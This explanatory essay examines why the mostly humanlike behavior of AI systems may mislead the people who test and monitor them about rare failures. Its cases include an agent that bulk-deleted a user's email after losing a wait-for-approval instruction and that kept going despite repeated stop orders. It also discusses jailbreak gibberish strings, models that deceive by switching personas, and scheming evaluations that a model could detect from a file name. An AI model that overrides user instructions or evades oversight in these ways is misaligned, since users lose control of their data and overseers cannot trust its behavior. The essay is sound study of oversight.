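# How mostly humanlike AI behavior misleads overseers about its rare divergent cases

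## The claim and the terms it uses

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, mostly write and act as a capable person would, but occasionally do something no capable person would do. The people who test, review and monitor these models have to judge them largely by their behavior. One worry in AI safety is that the models' usual resemblance to people leads these overseers to expect human kinds of failure, and so to miss or misread other kinds.

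In February 2026, for example, an AI agent began deleting email in bulk from the inbox of Summer Yue, who works at Meta on alignment (making AI systems act as their developers intend). The agent ran on OpenClaw, open-source software that lets a language model operate programs on the user's own computer. According to the post that Willison (2026) reproduces, Yue had told it to suggest what to archive or delete and to do nothing until she approved. This had worked for weeks in a test inbox before she used the agent on her real one. The screenshots show Yue asking at 6:00 pm what it was doing, then ordering it to stop at 6:01, 6:02 and 6:03, while the deletion commands continued. She could not stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer.

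If a human assistant had done this, destroying the mail after weeks of careful work while the employer shouted to stop, a reviewer would look for a motive, such as resentment or sabotage, or suspect some kind of breakdown. Hardly anyone would first ask how large the inbox was. Press coverage took a similar approach, as in The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission*.

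Yue gave a different cause. The real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, in which agent software shortens the record of a long session to fit the amount of text the model can take in. The shortened record left out the instruction to wait, so if Yue is right, the agent did not defy it. This is one user's diagnosis, and it does not explain why three later orders to stop had no effect (perhaps the software delivered new messages only after a run of commands had finished). Still, a reviewer thinking of a human assistant would expect a larger inbox to take more time, and would overlook the possibility that it could make the agent lose a crucial instruction, as it apparently did here.

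### Overseers, humanlike behavior and divergent cases

An overseer is anyone who tests, reviews or monitors an AI system's behavior, such as a developer running trials before release, an outside evaluator, or a user checking output. All of them are trying to predict how the system will behave. *Evaluating AI Evaluation* (Burden, 2024) argues that to call a system fit for purpose is to predict that it will perform acceptably in future, much as a university relies on entrance tests because it expects the scores to indicate later success. Yue's weeks of trials served as this kind of prediction about how the system would handle her real inbox.

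Humanlike behavior resembles what a competent person would say or do in the same situation, whatever process produces it. The definition leaves the process open because calling behavior humanlike can easily suggest a humanlike mind. The title of a framework for research on robots, *Humanlikeness as design, anthropomorphism as inference*, separates humanlikeness, a property of the machine, from anthropomorphism, the observer's attribution of human traits, abilities or motives to something that is not human.

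A divergent case is a rare case in which an AI system acts in a way that a person with the same track record would not. For example, many people would delete someone's mail out of spite, but a human assistant who had spent weeks asking permission before acting probably would not. Whether a case counts as divergent also depends on how much detail the description includes. Forgetting an instruction is ordinary human behavior, but forgetting it and then continuing to work after three orders to stop is much less so.

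Rarity and strangeness tend to arrive together in anecdotes, and they are different properties. Schneier and Sanders (2025), in *AI Mistakes Are Very Different from Human Mistakes*, an essay on security, give examples of several combinations. With the inbox added, they fill all four cells:

| | Humanlike | Not humanlike |
|---|---|---|
| **Common** | The answer shifts with the wording of the question, as people's answers do in opinion polls | The system answers the same question over and over, slightly reworded, with no sign of fatigue or annoyance |
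| **Rare** | The system gives way on a forbidden request because the user claims to be joking or to be someone else | The system answers a dangerous question that the user has drawn as a picture made of typed symbols; an agent empties an inbox while its owner orders it to stop |

Only the bottom right cell, for failures that are both rare and unlike a person's, holds divergent cases. Tireless repetition is unlike a person, but overseers see it daily and can plan around it. Schneier and Sanders recommend exploiting it by asking a model the same thing several ways and combining the answers. Giving way to an impostor is rare in ordinary use, but it is a humanlike failure, and anyone who has trained bank clerks knows how to test for it and what it means. In a divergent case, overseers have little experience of the system to draw on, and their experience of people may mislead them.

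### Why the output resembles human output

Developers first train a language model to predict text. They cut a very large body of writing, most of it by people, into short pieces. At each point the model assigns a probability to every piece that might come next. It then receives a penalty equal to the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the piece that did come next, which is about 0.7 for a probability of one in two and about 4.6 for one in a hundred. An automatic procedure repeatedly adjusts the model's internal numbers to lower the average penalty. In *All Too Human?*, Akbulut, Weidinger and colleagues (2024) trace the humanlike manners of such systems mainly to the text, which is full of first-hand accounts of human states and experiences. Programmers rarely write these manners in directly.

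The model is next trained on human approval, through reinforcement learning from human feedback. People rate its responses, and developers adjust the model to make the kinds they liked more likely. Since raters tend to like clear, polite and competent answers, the model's output becomes more like a good human assistant's. One hypothesis about the result, the persona selection model, is that the model learns to simulate many characters and later training selects and refines one of them, the assistant. Developers also add some humanlike cues on purpose, such as a name, a voice or a "typing" icon.

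Both kinds of training score only the model's output, which leaves open how the model produces it. Both also average over many examples, so situations that are common in the text or the raters' sessions have a large influence, and rare ones have very little. The model's resemblance to people should therefore be closest where examples are plentiful and less reliable elsewhere, such as in a session whose record the software has shortened partway through. This is an inference from the training procedure, not a measurement, and a model may well behave just as a person would in unfamiliar situations.

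### ELIZA and the psychology of anthropomorphism

People attributed minds to machines that produced text long before the text was any good. *ELIZA* (Weizenbaum, 1966) described a program that imitated a Rogerian psychotherapist, who mostly turns a patient's statements back as questions. The program searched each sentence for a keyword, split the sentence around it according to a template, and recombined the parts with a stock phrase. Given "It seems that you hate me", it found "you" and "me", kept the words between them, and printed "What makes you think I hate you". It would have done the same with any other words in between. If it found no keyword, it printed a remark without content or reused something from earlier in the conversation.

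Weizenbaum chose the psychiatric interview because a psychiatrist's ignorance looks deliberate. If a patient mentions a long boat ride and the psychiatrist says "Tell me about boats", the patient assumes the question has a purpose, not that the psychiatrist has never heard of boats. Weizenbaum argued that the speaker attributes this purpose, along with background knowledge and insight, to the partner whether or not the partner has any. Overseers could do the same with an AI system. When the system has been making sense, a strange output looks like a deliberate choice, so overseers may never recognize it as a failure.

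According to IEEE Spectrum, users confided in ELIZA even after Weizenbaum had explained how it worked, and his secretary, who had watched him build it, asked him to leave the room while she used it. *ELIZA Reinterpreted* (Shrager, 2024) adds that Weizenbaum meant the program to be a platform for studying how people interpret and misinterpret in conversation, not a chatbot. The secretary's story is now a standard illustration of what later writers call the ELIZA effect, but it supports less than people often take from it. A person may want privacy even with a diary, so her request does not show that she would have made the error that matters in oversight, which is predicting the program's next reply wrongly.

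Current chatbots can produce the effect in more ways than ELIZA could. *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* (2026) uses an example of ChatGPT going wrong to argue that the plain meaning of the chatbot's words encouraged users to misunderstand how it works and what it can do. ELIZA could turn a question back on the user, but a current model asked why it did something odd can produce a whole explanation, which Schneier and Sanders warn may be plausible and untrue.

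*On seeing human* (2007), by Nicholas Epley, Adam Waytz and John Cacioppo, gives the standard psychological account of when people anthropomorphize. It proposes that they do so more when knowledge about humans comes readily to mind and seems to apply, when they want to explain and predict another agent's behavior, and when they lack social connection. The first factor matters because everyone has a lifetime of knowledge about being a person and dealing with people, and nothing comparable about other kinds of agent, so inferences about an unfamiliar agent start from the human case. As Akbulut and colleagues stress, some cue that resembles a person must trigger this, and natural language is such a cue.

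Loneliness presumably matters little in a test laboratory. The other two determinants fit overseers rather well, because overseers read humanlike text all day and their job is to explain and predict behavior. According to the theory, the wish to predict also grows with anxiety about uncertainty, so overseers would be most inclined toward a human explanation just after a system has done something baffling. This is an extrapolation from a theory about people in general, and training or professional habit may well weaken the effect.

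An overseer can also be misled without believing that the machine has a mind. Human projection is the assumption that what predicts human performance, such as how hard a task is for people, also predicts AI performance. A reviewer who thinks of a model as only arithmetic can still assume that it can solve simple equations if it solves difficult ones.

### The three links and the evidence they need

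The claim is a chain of three statements, any of which could fail while the others hold:

1. AI behavior is mostly humanlike, with rare exceptions.
2. Overseers reason about AI systems from a human template.
3. Reasoning from that template makes them misread the exceptions.

Showing that AI behavior is mostly humanlike with rare exceptions requires comparing the number and kinds of errors that people and AI systems make on the same tasks. Anecdotes are a poor substitute because people rarely post about an agent that sorted their inbox correctly. Rare exceptions are also hard to count. If a failure occurs once in 10,000 sessions, a trial of 1,000 sessions has about a 90% chance of showing none, while a service that runs a million sessions a day will produce about a hundred. Burden also notes that the number of test samples needed for a given coverage grows exponentially with the number of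 ways in which tasks can vary.

Schneier and Sanders describe what a human template would contain. We expect human mistakes to occur at the edge of someone's knowledge, to cluster by subject, to increase with fatigue and distraction, and to be accompanied by admissions of ignorance. Many safeguards rely on these expectations, which is why casinos rotate their dealers. Whether overseers use such a template for AI is a question about people, so the evidence to look for is in the forecasts people make about AI systems and the tests they choose. One useful measure is the human generalization function, the rule by which people change their beliefs about how an AI will answer one question after seeing it answer another. Its predictions can be badly wrong when a system has jagged capability, failing at things people find easy and succeeding at things they find hard. Burden imagines a chess program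 that beats the world champion but loses to an amateur, and asks whether it is good at chess, a question that would rarely come up about a person.

The last statement is causal, and it is the hardest to test. Overseers who think in human terms and miss divergent cases might have missed them anyway, so an experiment would have to vary how humanlike a system seems, hold its failures fixed, and see whether the misreadings change. It would also have to compare human expectations with a fair alternative, since overseers must base their predictions on something. If a system behaves like a person in the great majority of cases, human expectations may predict its behavior better than any other guide available. In that case, dropping them would make oversight worse, even if they cause overseers to misread a few exceptions.

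"Misreading" covers four different mistakes, which the inbox case can illustrate. The overseer may not test for the case. Yue had tried the agent only on an inbox too small to trigger compaction, and *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great* (Goldman, 2026) quotes Yue calling the episode a "rookie mistake". The overseer may not notice the case when it happens. Yue noticed within minutes, but someone who had left the agent running overnight might have woken to a tidy inbox and been pleased. The overseer may give the case the wrong cause, such as rebellion when the software had dropped a line of text. Finally, the overseer may draw the wrong lesson about other cases. Someone who suspects defiance will worry about every task where the agent might prefer its own way, and will perhaps word the instruction more sternly. Suspecting compaction would instead lead them to worry about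 every long task, however harmless, and to keep the instruction where compaction cannot remove it.

### Rival explanations

The inbox case does not show that humanlikeness caused any of this. Engineers have long tested ordinary software on data sets that were too small, even though nobody thinks of that software as humanlike. Three other explanations could account for much of what the claim is meant to explain.

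One possible explanation is rarity alone. People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare (the prevalence effect), and they tend to rely on automated systems that usually work (automation bias). If rarity fully explains the problem, overseers should be just as bad at catching failures in a plainly mechanical system that fails equally rarely.

Fluency alone is another possible explanation. Smooth, well-organized prose may make readers less careful, whether a person or an AI wrote it. If so, polishing the text should make errors harder to notice even when readers know a person wrote it, and clumsy wording should make them easier to notice even when the system otherwise behaves like a person.

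Training for approval is harder to separate from the claim because it also helps make AI output humanlike. Burden notes that developers typically use human feedback to correct the faults that testers find. Faults that testers overlook or mistake for good answers go uncorrected, and raters may even reward them. After enough rounds, the remaining faults will tend to be ones that people like the testers do not catch, whether or not anyone had a human template in mind. Comparing models before and after such training would therefore not settle whether the claim is true, since humanlike manner and hard-to-spot errors could increase together without one causing the other. To separate the two explanations, an experimenter would have to show the same errors to different overseers and vary only how human the source appears.

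## Theoretical arguments about whether AI fails as people do

Overseers can observe a rare behavior only if it happens while they are watching, whatever they believe about AI. It therefore helps to work out first what an overseer with no expectations about people could learn from testing. The arguments about human templates concern what overseers add to that from their expectations about people.

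### What a clean test record rules out

If a system diverges from humanlike behavior once in 10,000 tasks, and each task is drawn independently from the same mix, the probability that 1,000 tests show no divergence is 0.9999^1,000, or about 0.905.

Testers have usually seen no failures and want to know how high the failure rate could still be. Surgeons have the same question about complications they have not yet seen. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends a simple formula to them, known as the "rule of three". If none of n patients has had the complication, and n is above 30, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for its probability is about 3/n.

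To derive it, call the unknown rate p. The chance of seeing no failure in n tests is (1 − p)^n, and the upper limit is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n.

A clean record of 1,000 tests is thus compatible with a failure rate as high as 3 in 1,000, or 3,000 divergent cases in a million uses. Lowering that limit to 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 clean tests. The limit is an upper bound rather than an estimate, and in this example it is 30 times the true rate. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a guide to drug safety, warns that the rule can make unobserved side effects look more frequent than they are.

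The same guide notes that the rule also applies to subgroups. If only 50 of the 1,000 tests were long sessions, the limit for long sessions is about 6%, and if none were, the tests set no limit for them. Summer Yue's trials in a small inbox included no long sessions.

Testers can learn more from a small test by measuring how likely each query is to produce a failure. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, estimate each query's elicitation probability, the chance that a randomly sampled answer will show the unwanted behavior. Even a request that a model almost always refuses has a small chance of producing that behavior. They convert each probability p into a score, −log(−log p), which rises with p. They then take the ten highest scores in the test and fit a straight line relating the score to the logarithm of the share of queries that exceed it.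 They extend the line to predict the highest score in a much larger set of queries.

Jones and colleagues used between 100 and 1,000 queries to forecast the highest probability that any single query among 10,000 to 90,000 would elicit an unwanted behavior. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true probability 72% of the time, and too low 34% of the time. This is a real improvement on counting failures and finding none. But testers must define the unwanted behavior in advance, such as giving instructions for making chlorine gas, and the method assumes that test queries resemble real ones. It therefore helps much less with strange failures than with rare ones, since testers cannot measure the probability of a behavior they have not thought of.

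### Why humanlike outputs inspire so much confidence

If 1,000 clean tests show so little, why do overseers feel that they know the system afterward?

Suppose an overseer gives even odds to two hypotheses, that a system is always humanlike or that it diverges in one output in 10,000 on average, and then sees 1,000 humanlike outputs. The probability of this record is 1 under the first hypothesis and 0.905 under the second. By Bayes' rule, the probability the overseer gives to the second hypothesis should fall from 50% to 0.905/(1 + 0.905), or about 47.5%. Lowering it to 5% takes about 29,400 humanlike outputs in a row, the number n at which 0.9999^n falls to 1/19.

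The same 1,000 outputs are devastating for other hypotheses:

| Share of outputs that diverge | Chance of 1,000 humanlike outputs | Belief afterwards, from even odds against "humanlike throughout" |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 ("alien throughout") | about 10^−301 | practically zero |
| 1 in 100 | 0.00004 | 0.004% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.37 | 27% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.905 | 47.5% |

An overseer who has read 1,000 normal outputs is right to be almost certain that the system is not alien in everything it does. The overseer can easily mistake this for certainty that the system is always humanlike. The same outputs barely support that second conclusion, which is the one that matters for rare cases.

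Starting from even odds was also a choice, and such choices matter when the record is clean. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) argues that priors meant to express ignorance can give conflicting estimates when an event has not yet occurred. For example, after 1,000 clean tests, a prior that makes every failure rate equally likely gives an expected rate of about 1 in 1,000, while the Jeffreys prior, another common choice, gives about half that. The paper recommends openly using whatever information is available to form the prior.

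Most overseers have information mainly about people. Someone who has worked with many human assistants may think there is only a 1% chance that a careful one will, about once in 10,000 tasks, do something no competent person would do. Seeing 1,000 normal tasks lowers that figure only to about 0.9%, so nearly all of the overseer's confidence predates the tests. Experience of people supports that confidence in a human assistant, but it supports the same confidence in an AI system only if AI systems fail roughly as people do.

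### The ability model

Overseers who use humans as a template for AI rely on it to predict both how often the AI will fail and what one failure implies about the next. Dreyfuss and Raux (2025), in *Human Learning about AI*, model this inference using the theory behind standardized tests. A person judging an agent assumes that it has a single level of ability, θ, and that each task has a known difficulty, δ. The chance of success, p(θ, δ), rises with ability and falls with difficulty.

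The argument rests mainly on the further assumption that as tasks get harder, a more able agent's success rate falls proportionally less than a less able agent's, and that as tasks get easier, its failure rate falls proportionally more. It follows that, as on a school exam, failing an easy question is stronger evidence of low ability than failing a hard one, and solving a hard question is stronger evidence of high ability than solving an easy one.

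The logistic function used in many such tests meets these assumptions:

p(θ, δ) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

Suppose an agent is equally likely to have ability 2 or ability 0, and faces either an easy task of difficulty −2 or a hard one of difficulty 2. An agent with ability 2 fails the easy task 1.8% of the time, and one with ability 0 fails it 11.9% of the time. A failure on the easy task therefore raises the probability that the agent has low ability from 50% to 11.9/(11.9 + 1.8), or about 87%. On the hard task, the failure rates are 50% and 88.1%, so a failure raises that probability only to about 64%. The failures also change the expected success rate on other tasks. For a task of difficulty 0, it starts at 69% and falls to 55% after a failure on the easy task, but only to 64% after a failure on the hard one.

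Nothing here is irrational if the difficulties are right. The trouble begins when overseers take them from people. Dreyfuss and Raux suppose that the difficulty a person perceives for an AI is a weighted average, λδ_H + (1 − λ)δ_A, where δ_H is the task's difficulty for humans, δ_A is its difficulty for the AI, and λ, between 0 and 1, is the degree of human projection. Suppose that the two tasks in the example are equally difficult for the AI, with δ_A = 0 for both. Belief in low ability after one failure is then:

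| Degree of projection | After failing the human-easy task | After failing the human-hard task |
|---|---|---|
| Full (λ = 1) | 87% | 64% |
| Half (λ = 0.5) | 85% | 73% |
| None (λ = 0) | 81% | 81% |

The two failures are equally informative, so each should raise the belief to 81%. An overseer who projects infers too much from the failure that looks silly and too little from the one that looks excusable, and the second error is larger in this example.

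Projection also affects which tests overseers run. If an agent solves the hard task, the overseer's belief that it has high ability rises to about 81%, and its expected success on the easy task rises to 96%. Testing the easy task then looks like a waste of time. But if the system fails at things people find easy, an overseer who skips the easy task skips the test that would reveal those failures.

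The model supports only part of the claim about overseers, though. It explains why they might fail to test for a divergent case and might draw the wrong lesson afterwards, but not why they would overlook one when it occurs. It implies nearly the opposite, that people who see an odd failure will overreact to it.

It may also wrongly assume that an AI system has a single ability. Dreyfuss and Raux acknowledge that it is an open question whether AI systems can be ranked consistently across tasks. If a system instead has isolated gaps, a failure reveals one gap and very little about anything else, so even an overseer who knew the correct task difficulties would generalize too far.

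Some projection is reasonable, however. Dreyfuss and Raux derive the weighted average by modeling a person who receives a noisy signal of how hard a task is for the AI and combines it with a starting guess based on human difficulty. When the signal is poor, relying on the guess is statistically sound. The accuracy of the resulting predictions depends on how closely AI difficulty follows human difficulty. Their tests, on mathematics problems, examine how heavily people rely on the guess.

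### The case for human templates

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), published by Anthropic in February, argues roughly that AI systems behave like people because something about how they work is humanlike. If this is right, overseers have good reason to start from what they know about people when predicting how an AI will behave. The argument begins with what predicting text requires. In one example, Linda asks her former colleague David to recommend her for a job, not knowing that he wants it himself. To continue the story plausibly, a language model has to keep track of what each of them wants and believes. A model trained on enough writing therefore becomes something like an author who can portray a vast range of characters, or personas.

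Later training turns this author into a chatbot by selecting which character it plays. In the formal version of the persona selection model, the language model begins with a probability distribution over characters the assistant might be, such as a helpful one, a rude one or a manipulative one. Each training example pairs an input with a desired output, adding weight to characters who would have given that output and removing it from those who would not. The result is still a distribution, and the text of a conversation can shift it again. An overseer who wants to predict the system should ask what the assistant character would do.

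Marks and colleagues distinguish the assistant, a character, from the language model that portrays it. They argue that attributing beliefs and goals to the language model may be a mistake, but that attributing them to the assistant is no stranger than attributing them to David. This distinction makes clear that the human template applies to the assistant, while loose talk about what "the AI" wants leaves that unclear.

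Marks and colleagues argue that training tends to reuse a language model's existing characters because adapting them is simpler than building a new kind of agent, much as evolution reshaped the same forelimb bones in different vertebrates. The model already contains characters who pursue goals in all sorts of circumstances, and developers train chatbots to do things that a helpful, knowledgeable person could plausibly do. Marks and colleagues accept that training could instead build a new kind of agent, since game-playing programs have learned chess and Go without any human examples. Anthropic's *persona selection model*, a shorter summary, adds that humanlike behavior appears to be the default and that the company would not know how to train an assistant without it.

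The theory predicts some effects of training that would otherwise be surprising. When researchers trained a model to insert security holes into code that users had asked for, it began to express a wish to harm people, even in unrelated conversations. According to the theory, this happens because sabotaging code unasked is what a malicious person would do, so the model learns to act like one. If the requests in the training examples explicitly ask for insecure code, the same outputs no longer suggest malice, and the broader change disappears. Similarly, a model trained to use archaic names for birds answered other questions as if it were the 19th century, for example by saying that the United States has 38 states.

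Marks and colleagues' most important prediction for overseers is that dangerous behavior will come from traits people recognize, such as ambition, paranoia or resentment. They also expect the model to represent these traits internally much as it represents them in people it has read about. If so, auditors could build detectors for a list of known traits without having to guess at alien ones.

Some evidence from inside the models fits this. *Whether, Not Which* (2026) studied emotion in language models using probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity. The probes detected emotional content as well in models trained only to predict text as in models later trained to follow instructions. This supports the idea that later training works with material already there. It is weaker evidence about rare behavior, since a system can represent emotions in a familiar way and still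 do something bizarre one time in 10,000. Marks and colleagues also warn that familiar representations may be easier to find, which would make the evidence look more favorable than it is.

### Odd mistakes as faulty execution

Marks and colleagues discuss several behaviors that seem to contradict the view that AI fails as people do. Models that are good at mathematics have stated that 9.11 is larger than 9.9. Asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, Claude Haiku 4.5 confirmed the sum in its private reasoning, told the user it was incorrect, then reversed itself and apologized. Researchers have also found strings of near-gibberish that make a model comply with a harmful request when added to it, though it is hard to see why any character would be more willing to help someone who types nonsense.

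Marks and colleagues answer with a story in which a character states that water boils at 50°C. The author may have wanted the character to be wrong. The author may also have been unable to do better, perhaps because they believed the same thing. Or the author may have chosen the number for a reason unrelated to the character, such as sending readers a coded message. Only the third explanation would count against the theory, and Marks and colleagues think typical AI mistakes are of the first two kinds. For example, a model that miscounts the letters in "strawberry" is portraying a competent assistant as well as it can, but does not know the answer.

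They explain the other cases similarly. In the arithmetic example, they suspect that the model has learned both that the assistant is knowledgeable and that it tends to answer "No" to simple yes-or-no questions about sums, and that it portrays these conflicting traits together badly. The gibberish strings exploit a flaw in the language model. An automatic search selects strings that make the reply begin with agreement, and the most plausible continuation is then to keep helping. Marks and colleagues compare this to changing a character's behavior by getting the author drunk.

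These explanations are plausible, but if humanlike outputs are attributed to the character and all other outputs to flaws in its portrayal, no output can count against the theory. The coded-message case is supposed to be the exception, but an overseer looking at one strange output usually cannot tell what purpose it served, if any.

The faulty-execution reading can be tested. If a mistake comes from a missing ability, the model should lack that ability in other settings too, and the mistake should become rarer as models improve. The strawberry example may well fit this pattern, but the arithmetic example does not, because the model had produced the right answer moments earlier. The arithmetic example therefore needs the separate explanation about conflicting directions. If that explanation is right, training away the habit of answering "No" should also remove the reversal. For the gibberish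 strings, researchers could check whether the model's internal representation of the assistant stays the same while its behavior changes.

Odd behaviors would be very hard to describe as bad acting if they served the same end across unrelated tasks and grew more effective in more capable models, so finding such behaviors would be a clearer refutation of that reading. Without tests of this kind, the reading is a reasonable guess, and each new mistake that fits it adds little support.

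Even if the theory is right, it helps overseers less than it may seem to. Marks and colleagues state that it predicts humanlike intentions, while the model's abilities limit how well the model carries them out. An overseer who asks what the assistant character would do should therefore still expect some surprising failures of execution. In the inbox case, a well-meaning character working from a shortened record could have deleted the mail just as a malicious one would. The theory might help explain the deletion afterward, since it directs attention to what the record contained when the agent acted, but it would not have helped anyone predict that a larger inbox would change the record.

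### How complete the theory is

Marks and colleagues are unsure how much of an AI system's behavior the assistant character explains. At one end of the range of views they describe, the language model is a neutral simulator, like an operating system, and all goal-directed behavior belongs to the characters it runs. At the other end, the model is a "shoggoth", named after a fictional monster, an alien agent that wears the assistant as a mask and could take it off. On this view, knowing the assistant perfectly would not be enough to predict the system.

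An intermediate possibility that is more troubling for overseers is a router, a mechanism that selects which character the model portrays. Suppose a model can portray Alice, whose knowledge runs through 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020, and developers train it to deny knowing about the 2024 Olympics. The model could learn to portray Alice as a liar, or it could learn to switch to Bob whenever the Olympics come up. Bob sincerely doesn't know about them, so the system would deceive the user without any character lying, and a reviewer who looked for signs of a guilty conscience would find none.

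Experiments by Marks and colleagues do not settle the matter. In one, they gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a text in which a user promises it a pleasant task if a coin lands heads and a harmful one if it lands tails, then had it continue the user's side. It wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1%. Across many variants of the test, the model before its later training usually gave both outcomes about equal probability. The assistant's preferences had leaked into text that the assistant was not supposed to be writing. This counts against the view that trained models only predict text, but they show that a shoggoth, a simulator with leaking characters, and a model biased toward stories that go the assistant's way could each produce this result.

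They also expect that much larger amounts of later training could make systems less like characters, though they did not notice this in 2025, when such training grew substantially. Pachocki (2026), the chief scientist at OpenAI, is more pessimistic. In *An Alien Mind*, he argues that machine intelligence comes from a fundamentally different process, so nobody can assume that it will generalize from human principles as people do. A model with generally good dispositions, trained hard enough on very difficult goals, can learn to bend its good-sounding thoughts to permit whatever achieves the goal. This is a serious objection to relying on a character for safety, but it is an odd example of alien behavior, because people often bend their principles to suit their goals.

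*I'm Bearish On Personas For ASI Safety* accepts that the theory is roughly true but argues that it will still fail for systems far more capable than people. No training text shows how a superintelligent Claude behaves, so the model would have to extrapolate, and the result might not be what people would want on reflection. This argument is about future systems and does not settle how well human templates work for an assistant doing ordinary office tasks.

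*Anthropomorphizing AI might be good, actually* argues that thinking of AI as humanlike may make overseers more careful, because people are goal-directed, deceptive and sometimes dangerous. The essay still predicts that early agents will reach wrong conclusions and pursue their goals in strange, non-human ways. On this view, comparing AI to people is a useful warning about what capable agents can do but a poor guide to the particular mistakes they will make.

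### The argument from alien mistakes

In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (May 2026), Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, examine how those mistakes could affect safety research. They consider a plan in which AI agents do a growing share of the work of establishing that the next generation of AI is safe. They assume that the agents are not scheming, or covertly pursuing hidden objectives, but argue that the resulting safety assessment could still be badly wrong because it would contain errors that nobody catches.

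One reason Bowkis and colleagues give is "alien mistakes". Agents work differently from people, so they will probably make errors unlike human ones, and reviewers may struggle to find these errors even when they would be easy to correct. Their example is an agent that builds a test for scheming and names the file `scheming_test.py`. If the model under test can see the file name, it can infer what the test is for and behave accordingly, which makes the result worthless even though the experiment seems to run normally. They add that models can sometimes recognize who wrote a text from subtle clues, so a model might also detect a test from clues that a human reviewer would never think to check.

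Bowkis and colleagues argue this point without reporting how often agents make such mistakes, or whether reviewers catch them less often than human ones. The mistake in their example is also less alien than it sounds, since a tired human researcher might well make it. Programmers routinely name files after their contents, and anyone who runs experiments on people knows that a revealing title on a questionnaire can spoil the answers.

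The step from "unlike a human error" to "hard for humans to spot" also needs more support, because many unhuman errors are conspicuous. Readers need no special training to object to the claim that 3 + 5 = 8 is incorrect, and the ability model implies that such errors will make people more suspicious. `scheming_test.py` is hard to catch because the work looks normal and the flaw is in a detail that reviewers don't habitually check. The argument is therefore most convincing for mistakes that have a strange cause or location but look ordinary. Bowkis and colleagues treat training for human approval as a separate reason why the remaining errors would be hard to see, and such training could make errors look ordinary even without a human template.

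They also use the persona selection model to illustrate how a whole body of research can create misplaced confidence. Suppose that ten papers each provide evidence that a new system is not scheming, and that each would halve the odds of scheming on its own. Starting from even odds, ten independent papers would reduce the probability to about 0.1%. Now suppose that all ten rely on the persona selection model, and that there is a 10% chance that it is the wrong framework and the papers provide no evidence. If the papers leave that 10% doubt unchanged, the probability of scheming is about 5%, some fifty times higher. Basing every safety argument on the same human template can therefore be dangerous even if the template is usually right.

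The two positions are closer than the labels "humanlike character" and "alien mistakes" suggest. Marks and colleagues predict humanlike intentions with flawed execution, and Bowkis and colleagues describe agents that mean no harm but make mistakes a person would not. Both would accept that a well-meaning agent could ruin a safety test through a file name. They differ over the source of danger. Marks and colleagues expect dangerous behavior to grow out of familiar traits, which would make looking for those traits a promising way to audit a system. Bowkis and colleagues describe a route to catastrophe that involves no bad trait, so an auditor who searched only for ambition or resentment would miss the file name. How much this matters in practice depends on how often AI errors differ from human ones, which neither group measured.

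## How AI errors compare with human errors

If a person and an AI system each answer 80 of 100 questions correctly, their equal scores don't show whether they failed on the same 20 questions or on 20 different ones. An overseer who knows what people find hard can predict the system's failures fairly well if the questions are the same, but that knowledge is little help if they are different.

*On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines* (Ying, Collins and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes "human-level" systems, which match people's accuracy, from "human-like" ones, which also share people's uncertainties and errors. Many tests meant to measure humanlikeness contain no human data. When Ying and colleagues had 117 people answer questions from nine such tests, on matters like irony and social support, people agreed with the official answers only 69.7% of the time on average. On social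 support they agreed just 45% of the time, so a model with a perfect score there would be answering quite unlike a person.

### Error consistency

Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, introduced a measure for comparing errors item by item. Error consistency, written κ, is the agreement between two agents on which items they get wrong, beyond what their accuracies predict:

κ = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp)

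Here c_obs is the share of items on which the two agents are both right or both wrong. The share expected by chance, c_exp, is p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂), where p₁ and p₂ are their accuracies.

In the example of 80 correct answers each, c_exp is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.68. If the person and the system share 4 of their 20 errors, they are both wrong on 4 questions and both right on 64, so c_obs is also 0.68 and κ is 0. This is the overlap we would expect if their errors were unrelated. If they share 12 errors, c_obs rises to 0.84 and κ to 0.5. If they share all 20, κ is 1.

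Geirhos and colleagues applied this to image recognition. People saw each picture for a fifth of a second and chose among 16 categories, such as car, dog or chair. Neural networks classified the same pictures. The most revealing pictures combined the shape of one object with the surface texture of another. On these, the average κ between two people was 0.331. Between people and ResNet-50, a standard network, it was 0.068, barely above chance. Between ResNet-50 and CORnet-S, a network designed to resemble the primate visual system, it was 0.711. The two networks failed on the same pictures far more consistently than two people did, so their errors were systematic but unlike those people made.

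More recent models make errors much more like people's. *More Accurate, Less Human* (Athreya and Malladi, 2026) tested 45 models, including 23 commercial ones from the GPT-5, Claude and Gemini families, on recognizing objects from black silhouettes. The average consistency between two people (κ) was 0.489. Thirty-four models were more accurate than the human observers, but only four of those, led by Claude Opus 4.6, matched this level of consistency. The median for the other 30 was 78% of the human level.

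The values of 0.07 and nearly 0.5, six years apart, are not directly comparable, because the new test used only 80 silhouettes, and Geirhos and colleagues had already seen the gap between people and networks narrowing on silhouettes. *LAION-C* (2025), which used a different set of distorted images, found values between 0.15 and 0.45. In Athreya and Malladi's data, κ between two human observers also varied widely, from 0.15 to 0.81, so some pairs of people agree less about which images are hard than a typical model agrees with people.

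### Human mistakes in language models

Language models also reproduce some human mistakes closely. For *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, Studdiford and Lupyan (2026) gave 142 people and 46 models short everyday scenarios. In one, a pot of soup is on the table, Ali turns on the stove, and the reader has to say whether the soup gets warmer or colder. The soup gets colder because it is not on the stove, but both people and models tend to miss this. The wording also affects people's answers more than it should. 79% answered correctly when the scenario had coffee on the table, but fewer than 1% did when it had stew.

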